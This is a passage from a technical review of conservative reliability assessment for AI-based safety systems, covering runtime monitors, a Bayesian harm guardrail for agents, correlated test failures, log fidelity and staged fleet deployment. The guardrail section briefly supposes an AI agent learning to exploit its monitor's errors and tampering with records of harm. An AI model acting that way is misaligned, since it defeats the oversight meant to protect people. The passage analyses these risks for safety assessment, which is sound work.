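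Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the same threshold and tested six unfamiliar kinds of image. On average, the detector found only 34.2% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. That average includes cartoons, sketches and tattoos, which matter little on a road. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4%, compared with about 68% when out-of-distribution detectors served as the monitor. The trained monitor's advantage shrank from 19 percentage points to about three, so an assessor cannot assume that a coverage figure from ordinary photographs will hold in bad weather.

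### A simple safety bag

Engineers can instead surround a learned component with a "safety bag", which prevents the component's failures from putting the system in a hazardous state. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of collision avoidance that uses lidar or radar and simple rules. Such a monitor can check the state of the system instead of the AI's outputs, and intervene at the last moment when intervention is still effective.

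A monitor that uses rules can still have a large m. The monitor in the driving simulator was a safety bag of this kind, and it missed between 24% and 46% of crashes, depending on the controller and the traffic. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a monitor that checks formal rules about how detected objects behave over time. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception network did not flag, such as a nearby pedestrian vanishing from its output, and raised no false alarms in normal driving. With two misses in 31 failures, the 95% upper bound on m is still 19%.

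In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered this error. *Taming Silent Failures* classes the misses as a specification gap, not as monitor failures. The distinction helps engineers, who can add a rule, but for the assessor both cases are undetected failures and count towards m.

The figures for learned and rule-based monitors come from different tests, so they don't show which type is better. Rule-based monitors have an advantage in evidence because engineers can prove that such a monitor detects every violation of its property. They then need to estimate only how often the primary fails without violating that property. For a learned monitor, they have to estimate all of m from samples.

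Simple rules are also sometimes too crude. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a factory robot can avoid people by comparing its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal does not distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for everything would be almost useless.

Winther and Fredriksen argue that it doesn't really matter whether the AI keeps learning, because a safety bag treats it as a black box. This is true if the safety function handles every hazardous state. If it handles only some, the simulator results contradict the argument, since further learning changed which hazards reached the monitor and so changed its coverage.

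### A guardrail that assumes the worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that bounds the risk of each action before an AI agent takes it. The monitor assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works and updates them using Bayes' theorem as data arrive. It rejects an action if harm is too probable under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

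Suppose there are three hypotheses, with posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these hypotheses, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The posterior-weighted average is about 0.9%, so a monitor that used the average would allow the action if its limit were 5%. With the same limit, a monitor that used the highest of the three probabilities of harm would reject it. The result depends on whether a hypothesis with a probability of 1% is plausible enough to count.

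Bengio and colleagues use a number α between 0 and 1 to decide which hypotheses the bound takes into account. They rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. In the example, an α of 0.05 excludes the third hypothesis and gives a bound of 2% on the action's risk. Lowering α to 0.005 keeps that hypothesis and raises the bound to 60%.

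Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem states that if α is smaller than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that the monitor keeps.

The proof relies on the data rarely making the true hypothesis look very improbable. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the expected reciprocal of its posterior probability never rises, so the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays at or above δ × w, it exceeds α, so the monitor keeps the true hypothesis in its set and the highest value in the set is at least the true value.

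This version allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule is eventually enough. The monitor multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under it, and bases its bound on the hypothesis with the largest product. The theorem guarantees only that this bound holds after some finite number of observations, but does not give that number, so an assessor cannot tell when the bound has begun to apply.

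Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case over many priors, the method needs a complete prior and takes the worst case over many hypotheses under that prior.

### What the guarantee costs

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. The average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gives 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

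With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. For values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over the hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Since each hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing for an α above about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005.

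A limit on the risk of each action also allows the total risk to grow. If the guardrail accepts only actions whose bound is at most C, the chance of any harm over T actions is at most

δ + T × C.

For a million actions, a C of 10⁻⁹ and a δ of 10⁻³ give a total of 0.002. In the game, a C of 0.1 was so loose that even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis allowed many explosions. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of games would end in one within 25 turns.

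The theorem also requires the true hypothesis to be in the set with a prior probability above zero. This was certain in the game, but nobody can list every hypothesis about a real environment. If an assessor is only 99% sure that the set contains the truth, the conservative calculation adds 0.01 to the total risk, five times the 0.002 in the example. The closest hypothesis in the set may not help, because it can predict the observations well and still be wrong about harm.

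The monitor also needs a usable definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues discuss two hypotheses that differ only in whether "harm" means actual harm or a record of harm. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the records then fail, the data begin to favour the second, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both hypotheses at least until the first failure. It could therefore reject an action that would tamper with the records, if the correct hypothesis treats tampering as harmful.

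Bengio and colleagues list further open problems. Even with unlimited data, some hypotheses may still treat harmless actions as dangerous, and nobody has bounded how much this would restrict the agent. Complete hypotheses about a realistic world are too large to handle, and finding the most cautious plausible one for each action is hard. They suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior probabilities and help with the search.

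But the theorem assumes exact probabilities. A network that approximates them can underestimate the risk of an action, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to keep the agent from learning to exploit such errors. Until someone can bound the approximation error, the guardrail is another learned monitor, and the assessor has to estimate m from the agent's dangerous actions. If the agent has learned to find the guardrail's errors, m could be close to 1 even if the guardrail is accurate on almost all other actions.

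## When does test data mislead a cautious assessor?

When nobody can prove that a monitor is perfect, the bound on the system depends on test data. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that test outcomes are independent, that the tests contain the same mix of demands as real use, and that the records include every relevant detail. Conservative Bayesian inference does not protect the assessor if one of these assumptions is false.

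### Failures that come in bursts

Failures often cluster. An aircraft may stay in turbulent weather for some time, and a program with a corrupted internal state may fail on every input until someone restarts it. The Klotz model, from 1973, describes such clustering with two numbers. One is the pfd, x. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. For the overall share of failures to stay at x, a success must be followed by a failure with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n demands without a failure is then

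(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent and this becomes (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger than x, failures and successes each cluster. If it is smaller, the outcomes tend to alternate.

Suppose a system has a pfd of 10⁻³ and λ is 0.9, so that failures come in bursts of ten on average. A burst begins only about once in 10,000 demands, so the system has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 demands without a failure, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. A failure-free test gives evidence of how rarely bursts begin but not of how long they last, so the zero-failure rule would need ten times as many demands here. If λ is 1, the system either fails every demand or passes every one, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

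### A small doubt about independence

An assessor seldom knows λ, but may be fairly sure that the outcomes are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include the remaining doubt in the prior. They consider three assessors who are between 60% and 83% confident that a protection system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. Each also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between successive outcomes and 5% to negative correlation. As failure-free demands accumulate, the worst-case confidence of all three rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

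*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows why with a simpler prior. An assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. The table shows the least confidence in this claim both when the assessor is certain that the tests are independent and when they give a 1% probability to positive correlation.

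| Failure-free demands | Independence certain | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The worst-case prior puts the doubtful 1% on a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and a λ of 1, which passes a test of any length with probability 99.99%. It puts the favourable 75% on a system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵, which has a 0.7% chance of passing 500,000 demands. A run of 500,000 successes is therefore stronger evidence for the correlated system than for the good one.

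Cases similar to this extreme one can occur in practice. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may all be unusually easy, or that the program that checks the results may not recognise failures. Running more tests on the same rig cannot rule out either explanation. Doubt about negative correlation has no visible effect on these results, because a long failure-free run is evidence against alternating outcomes.

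The decline stops if the system may be free of faults, because a fault-free system also passes every test. In their nuclear example, Salako and Zhao consider a protection system that the assessor believes to be fault-free with 70% probability. If φ is the probability of positive correlation, the confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ approaches

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9999φ).

Confidence can never exceed 93.3% if φ is 5%, or 98.6% if φ is 1%. If φ is 30%, which covers all the cases in which the system has faults, testing adds practically nothing to the original 70%.

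A much smaller doubt about independence can greatly weaken a high-confidence claim. After 100,000 failure-free demands, an assessor with 70% prior confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ can claim a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence if certain that the outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao find that a 0.35% doubt about independence raises this bound to 0.1 or more. If the assessor instead has 70% prior confidence that the system is fault-free, the same doubt raises the bound only from 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

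Assessors can reduce the doubt with evidence about the test procedure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider independence reasonable for reactor protection because the system normally resets after each trip, so the software always starts from the same state. The result is also easy to check, since every simulated incident should trip the reactor. Neither argument applies to a car, which carries its state from one mile to the next.

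### Why a failure can help

For automated cars, Salako and Zhao use a target of 10⁻¹⁰ fatal events per mile and a claim of 10⁻⁸, roughly the human rate. With 90% prior confidence in the target and a 1% doubt about independence, confidence in the claim peaks at 98.8% after about 680 million fatality-free miles and is still 97% after ten billion. The upper limit on confidence therefore matters more here than the eventual decline.

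A single failure followed by a success can remove this limit on confidence, because it rules out λ = 1, under which a failure would be followed only by more failures. The worst-case prior must then use a less extreme correlation, which a long enough run of successes makes implausible. Confidence can then approach certainty, but this takes far more miles than reaching the peak in the failure-free case. Each further failure increases the mileage needed, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

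This only works if the assessor's confidence in the target is greater than the probability they give to positive correlation rather than independence. Otherwise, an isolated failure permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because all the probability of meeting the target could belong to systems whose failures never occur singly, and the isolated failure rules them all out.

### The wrong mix of demands

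Even with independent outcomes, the tests may contain too few demands of one type. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what an assessor can still claim. Suppose that class i makes up a share pᵢ of real demands, that the system passed all nᵢ tests of that class, and that its unknown pfd on the class is qᵢ. The chance of passing every test is at most e^(−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + …)). For 95% confidence, the assessor excludes all combinations of pfds for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

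n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ 3.

The system's pfd is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, and the assessor wants its largest possible value. The worst case uses the whole allowance of 3 on the class with the fewest tests relative to its real frequency, so

system pfd ≤ 3 × (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the tests follow the real profile, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the zero-failure rule.

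In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which would support a pfd of 10⁻³. The rarest class has only six tests, because the engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of demands. If it really makes up 10.2%, the formula gives a bound of 3 × 0.102/6, or about 0.05. The exact bound is 0.04, forty times the original claim, because six successes show only that the system fails on at most 39% of demands in a class that accounts for a tenth of real use.

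A few extra tests remove most of this sensitivity. Suppose any one class could be up to ten percentage points more frequent than expected. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, the worst possible bound falls from 0.04 to about 2.3 × 10⁻³. With 300 more tests of every class, 1,500 in total, it returns to 10⁻³. Bishop and Povyakalo also checked Ehrenberger's earlier formula, which averages over the classes instead of taking the worst. It gives 2.07 × 10⁻³ for the original 3,000 tests, about a twentieth of the true bound.

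The formula still assumes that the tests within each class resemble real demands of that class. Tests for a class called "pedestrian crossing the road" do not meet this assumption if they all take place in daylight.

### Situations that nobody tested

If a class of demands has no tests, the system might fail on every demand in it. The system's pfd can then be as high as that class's share of real demands, plus the bound for the tested classes. If 0.5% of real demands are of a kind that never appears in the tests, no number of successes on the other 99.5% can support a bound below 5 × 10⁻³.

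The assessor therefore has to bound the share of untested situations, and can use the zero-failure rule for this too. If 3,000 independent situations from real use all belong to tested classes, the untested share is at most 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would need about three million such situations, as many as a direct test of the system would. But they are easier to collect, because the system does not have to be in control. For an automated car, they could come from recordings of human driving.

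### Simulated tests

Engineers can easily simulate any mix of scenarios, but the simulated system may fail more or less often than the real one. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between simulated and real estimates into chance variation in the simulated tests, chance variation in the real tests, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulations reduces only the chance variation in the simulated tests.

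In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. The first comparison gives only 83% confidence, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. The simulator passes after engineers improve it. A final 50,000 simulated scenarios then put the near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

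That interval is for the simulator. Adding the permitted error of two percentage points gives an upper limit for the car of about 5%, the same as the 500 real scenarios give on their own. The 50,000 simulated runs therefore do not improve the conservative bound in this example.

The check is even less useful for rare failures. If the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per scenario, 500 real scenarios have a 95% chance of containing no failures. A simulator in which the car never fails would then match the real data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and want assessors to combine such comparisons with evidence about the simulator's physical models and development, but they leave the method to future work.

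### A log without the type of failure

A log can also record every failure and still omit important information. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a car's monitor that allows or blocks each action proposed by the primary. Each decision is a false alarm with probability P, a missed detection with probability Q, or correct with probability 1 − P − Q. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the total failure probability, P + Q, is at most b.

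If a detailed log shows k₁ false alarms and k₂ missed detections in n decisions, the probability of that record is

P^k₁ × Q^k₂ × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂).

A coarse log gives only the total number of failures, k, and its probability is

(P + Q)^k × (1 − P − Q)^(n − k).

The assessor is 90% confident that the developers achieved a total failure probability of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor also believes that no monitor of this kind is perfect. The weaker form of this belief puts a lower bound on the total P + Q, while the stronger form puts separate lower bounds on P and Q, for example 10⁻¹⁵ each.

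In Salako and Muhammad's first scenario, the monitor has no failures. Both expressions then reduce to (1 − P − Q)ⁿ, so the missing detail makes no difference. As in the earlier car example, which used the same figures, 69 million successes are enough for a bound of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

In the second scenario, the monitor fails once after confidence in the bound reaches 95%. The table shows the total number of decisions then needed to support the same bound, both with a floor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the total and with separate floors of 10⁻¹⁵ each.

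| Log | Belief about the floor | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Either | 1.49 billion |
| Detailed | Separate floors | 1.57 billion |
| Detailed | Total only | no number is enough |

The last result comes from the weaker belief, which sets a lower bound only on the total failure probability. That bound allows for a good monitor that never raises false alarms but sometimes misses detections. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, the worst-case prior puts the whole favourable 90% on such a monitor. The false alarm rules it out, and the confidence stays at zero however many correct decisions follow. If the failure was a missed detection, the worst-case prior puts the 90% on a monitor that never misses, with the same result. The coarse log doesn't record the type of failure, so a failure can't rule out the good monitor, whose total failure probability is above zero.

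Separate floors prevent this, but the two assessors can still need very different amounts of evidence. For the bound in the table, knowing the type adds only about 5% to the evidence needed. Salako and Muhammad also consider a much stricter claim, barely above the developers' target. This claim takes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions before the failure. After the failure, the assessor with the detailed log needs about 10¹³ more, and the assessor with the coarse log needs about 10¹⁰ more.

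The coarse calculation is conservative for an assessor who has only the coarse log. But the worst-case confidence would be lower whichever type the failure turned out to be, so an assessor who relies on the coarse result can claim more confidence by not checking the type. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed detections, and one of each. This is safe because, for any given prior, the coarse result is a weighted average of the detailed results, so the lowest of them cannot be higher than it.

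If the assessor can justify only a floor under the total, this remedy gives zero confidence after any failure. To claim more, they need evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad cite pedestrian detectors, where tests of leading systems have repeatedly found both false alarms and missed people. Such tests support the belief that neither probability is zero, but they cannot establish a value as small as 10⁻¹⁵. The exact size of each floor matters less than having one above zero. In the example in the table, making both floors ten times lower adds about 210 million decisions to the 1.57 billion.

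These figures also rely on the assumption that the monitor's decisions are independent, but a monitor may judge nearly the same situation many times in a few seconds. Salako and Muhammad examined this assumption with a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one. As with the Klotz model, any doubt about independence eventually made the worst-case confidence fall towards zero as failure-free decisions accumulated.

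### Did the monitor need to intervene?

To record the type of failure, somebody has to decide whether each intervention was necessary. If the monitor allows an action and nobody else intervenes, later events usually show whether it was safe. But if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or there may never have been any danger. A missed detection can also be hidden if a human driver brakes before it has any consequences.

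Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found that researchers studying automatic emergency braking use three definitions of a "required" intervention: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was critical by some objective measure, or a collision would otherwise have happened. They ran a simple braking system on drone recordings of real traffic and asked three people with a background in automotive engineering to judge its interventions. All three gave the same rating in only 73% of 204 cases.

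Betschinske and Peters propose a fixed rule based on the third meaning. They calculate where the car would have gone if it had kept to its actual path with constant acceleration, and keep the other road users' movements as recorded. If the car would have touched another road user, the intervention counts as justified. Otherwise, including when the data are doubtful, it counts as a false alarm. The rule classed 36 interventions as justified and 168 as false alarms. It can still overstate how much the monitor helped, because in 18 of the 36 justified cases the driver could have avoided the collision by braking very slightly harder or accelerating slightly less.

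Counting doubtful interventions as false alarms is conservative for the monitor's false-alarm rate, but not for the primary's failure rate. A justified intervention means that the primary did something dangerous, so counting it as a false alarm makes the primary look safer. An assessor who needs both rates should therefore count each doubtful intervention as a false alarm when estimating the monitor's false-alarm rate, and as justified when estimating the primary's failure rate.

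Other road users' reactions add more uncertainty. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo simulates what its cars would have done if a human operator had not taken over. If the simulated car overlaps with another vehicle's recorded position, the two might still not have collided, because the other driver could have reacted. Waymo therefore also models other road users' behaviour in some cases. This is more realistic, but the estimated number of collisions then depends on how readily the simulated drivers avoid them.

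Salako and Muhammad assume that all such labels are correct. In their second scenario, if an assessor wrongly accepted one false alarm as a justified intervention, the log would appear free of failures and 69 million decisions would seem to be enough. With the correct label, at least 1.5 billion would be required.

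## What can be claimed early in operation and after a change?

A new airliner model may enter service after only about a thousand test flights, although the whole fleet will make many millions. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. No test programme can support a prediction over so many flights, but they argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the flights of the first six months, when few of the new aircraft are in service. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a claim about the next six months, when more will be flying.

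### Predicting the next period

Suppose a system has handled k demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will handle the next k as well. Before operation began, the assessor gave it a probability g of being fault-free. A fault-free system succeeds in both periods. A faulty system with pfd q gets through one period with probability y = (1 − q)ᵏ and through both with probability y². By Bayes' theorem,

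P(no failure in the next k demands) = [g + (1 − g)y²] / [g + (1 − g)y].

The assessor does not know y. If it is close to 1, even a faulty system hardly ever fails. If it is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already. The danger is greatest in between. Writing a for the odds g/(1 − g) and setting the derivative to zero gives

y = √(a² + a) − a,

and the chance of success at this point is 2y. If g is 0.9, then a is 9, y is √90 − 9 = 0.487, and the chance of success is 97.4%. For k = 1,000, the most damaging pfd is about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

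Strigini and Povyakalo proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that spreading the faulty systems over several pfds cannot make the result worse. The 97.4% therefore holds whatever the pfd of a faulty system is. The same method works for a longer or shorter future period, and the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future to past operation.

| Future period compared with past | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 |
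|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Equally long | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Five times as long | 65% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| A hundred times as long | 52% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A reactor protection system that is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 in testing falls in the first row. In the last row, the guarantee is hardly better than g.

If the assessor gives no probability to the system being fault-free, g is 0 and the formula reduces to y. A pfd close enough to 1 makes y arbitrarily small, so the guaranteed chance of success is zero, however long the operating record. With a uniform prior, the chance of success would be about one half, as in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, but that figure comes entirely from the choice of prior.

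A uniform prior is also misleading when the assessor does believe the system may be fault-free. Suppose g is 0.9 and the assessor treats all pfds of a faulty system as equally likely. After 1,000 demands without failure, the risk of a failure in the next 1,000 appears to be 1 in 18,000, whereas the worst case is 1 in 38. Strigini and Povyakalo call this prior's apparent caution deceptive. Under this prior, most faulty systems fail very often, so a short test seems to rule out nearly all of them.

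### Growing a fleet in stages

Nobody can plausibly claim that the driving software of a car on public roads is fault-free, but over a short enough period a very low accident rate is almost as good as zero, as it is for quasi-perfect reactor channels. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses this to plan the growth of a fleet. The operator chooses an acceptable risk of a mishap for each stage, then uses the formula to calculate how much further operation the mishap-free record so far can support. If that operation is also free of mishaps, the next stage can be larger.

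In the example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a car's accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is close to the paper's figure for human drivers, and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap. The decision maker can then use the operating record to justify about three times as much future operation as past operation. Each test car drives 10,000 km a month, and the fleet grows from one car to three and then nine. The last two columns of the table are calculated with the prediction formula.

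| Month | Cars | Car-months completed before | Largest risk of a mishap | Average risk per km at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 9% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

After the third month, the fleet has completed 13 car-months, which supports a claim about the next 39. If the fleet stays at nine cars, it will complete those in 4.3 months. The approximation works for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres, over which a rate of 10⁻⁸ per kilometre adds only a 1% risk.

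The first month does not meet the 10% limit because no earlier operation supports it. The worst-case risk is the whole 20% doubt, so the operator needs other protection, such as a safety driver or a strong backup claim.

A growing fleet also uses up its supported operation faster. Bishop and colleagues consider special-purpose vehicles, such as driverless trucks in a mine, which might be simple enough for 92% confidence that they are fault-free. At that level, past operation supports five times as much future operation with 95% confidence. Five vehicles running for two years complete 120 vehicle-months, which supports 600 more. Those 600 would last the same five vehicles ten years, but they last only about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles every month. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the supported period above 15 months.

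The scheme assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. But a single test car cannot cover every region where the fleet will later drive, and driving in summer gives little evidence about safety in winter. One accident also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be strong evidence that the car is much worse than intended. Later it becomes a defect, because even an acceptably safe fleet eventually has accidents. A car that exactly meets a target of 10⁻⁸ accidents per kilometre has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres, and a 50% chance in its first 70 million.

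### Koopman's objection

In *SCSC Talk: Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. He objects both to arguments from accumulated mileage and to arguments that start from a belief that the system is probably perfect. In his slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is unsafe.

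The schedule above shows why this objection is serious. It allows an average risk per kilometre of about 300 times the assumed human rate in the second month and about 100 times in the third. The real risk may be far lower than these upper limits, but the people who share the road with the cars have not agreed to the limits or to the real risk.

A clean record also does little to rule out a moderately dangerous car. If the car's accident rate is 10⁻⁶ per kilometre, 100 times the human rate, the fleet has an 88% chance of completing all 130,000 km without an accident. The bound for the next stage remains valid, because such a car would probably get through that stage as well. But the fleet keeps growing, and the operator may not learn that the car is dangerous until somebody is hurt.

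Bishop and colleagues could reply that conventional approval also leaves doubt. In a 2023 talk, *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, they point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had approved before its disasters. Staged growth limits how many vehicles operate while the doubt is greatest. Bishop and colleagues also want strict monitoring so that operators find dangerous flaws early.

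The 10% limit is only an example. With the same threefold growth, a limit of 1% would require about 98% initial confidence instead of 80%. The method also works equally well if the operator counts every violation of a safety limit, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians, as a "mishap" and stops the expansion at the first one. The operator could then discover a dangerous car before it injures anyone, provided that such violations usually precede accidents.

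These replies answer much of the objection, but they depend on strong evidence before the first drive. With 80% confidence, the formula itself allows a 20% risk in the first month, which supports Koopman's case against relying on mileage. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. The earlier *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that deployment decisions should combine testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. That kind of evidence could justify a higher g, so the two approaches are compatible. They still differ on whether possible future benefits can justify risk now. Koopman (2023) told San Francisco's transport authority that they cannot, and that policy should require deployment to "do no harm". The prediction formula can't settle this disagreement, because it only calculates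 the risk and can't determine who should accept it.

### When a better system replaces an old one

Koopman makes the same objection to phased software updates, in which a company installs a new version on a few cars before the rest. Strictly, an update resets the test record, just as a repair does, but regulators often accept evidence from the old system if the new one is at least as good. American rules for medical devices call this "substantial equivalence", and French railway law requires changes to be "globally at least equivalent".

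Suppose the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system's pfd and is certain that the new system is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using the old distribution as the prior for the new system becomes optimistic once the new system has handled some demands without failure, even though this prior includes no credit for any improvement.

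For example, suppose the old system has a 90% chance of having a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and a 10% chance of having a pfd of 0.1. If the assessor uses these figures for the new system, 1,000 failure-free demands practically rule out the bad case, and the expected pfd falls to 10⁻⁵. But the developers may have reduced the pfd only to 10⁻³ in the bad case and left it unchanged in the good case. This partial improvement makes the bad case harder to detect, because a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 demands. The expected pfd after the test is then 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

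Littlewood and colleagues find the least favourable improvement for a given distribution of the old system's pfd. In one example, that distribution is a Beta with a mean of about 10⁻³, and the new system handles 100,000 demands without failure. Reusing the old distribution for the new system gives an expected pfd of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, but the upper bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times higher.

Doubt about the improvement matters even more. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the bound after the same test is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and further testing can never bring it below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Confidence that the old system is fault-free removes this limit. If the old system has a 50% chance of being fault-free and the new one a 90% chance of being no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both are fault-free, and tests of the new system can then lower the bound indefinitely.

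Developers therefore need evidence that a change is an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues think that a programmer who fixes a bug is more likely to succeed than to make things worse, which would support a cautious 50% confidence that the fix is an improvement. Adding a monitor to an existing system could justify much higher confidence, though not certainty, since the monitor might introduce a fault of its own.

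### Updates to a growing fleet

Later papers by Salako, Strigini, Zhao and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou extended this analysis to automated vehicles that have been improved. Bishop and colleagues applied the idea to bootstrapping. If an update is certain not to reduce safety, the operator can count the old version's mishap-free operation as the new version's, and any error will be pessimistic.

This is consistent with the 2020 result, because the prediction formula already assumes the least favourable pfd for a faulty system. If the new version is faulty, the old one was at least as bad, and so at least as likely to have failed during its period of operation. The old version's clean record is therefore at least as strong evidence against a fault in the new version as the same record from the new version would be.

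If the operator is not certain that the update is harmless, a safe approach is to add the probability that it is harmful to the old version's risk bound. Suppose the old version's record supports a 2.6% bound on the risk for the next period, and the operator is 99% sure that the update has not made the car less safe. The bound for the new version is then 3.6%. Twelve such updates in a year would add 12 percentage points to the bound, unless the company has further evidence that a bad update would increase the risk only slightly.

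### Moving to a new environment

Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics also applies when the system stays the same and its environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no harder than the old one. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, the unit that tracks a rocket's motion. Engineers believed that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the platform, but they were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was destroyed in 1996.

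In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider an automated car that has driven through a city's winter and will now drive through its summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car's chance of failure per driving scenario is at most 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. The claim is that the car's chance of failure per scenario in summer is at most 10⁻³.

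With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and the gain is described as levelling off. On these figures, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

The benefit is limited because the assessor has a 10% doubt that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. This doubt allows for a car that never fails in winter but fails in slightly more than one summer scenario in 1,000, and a failure-free winter record is no evidence against such a car.

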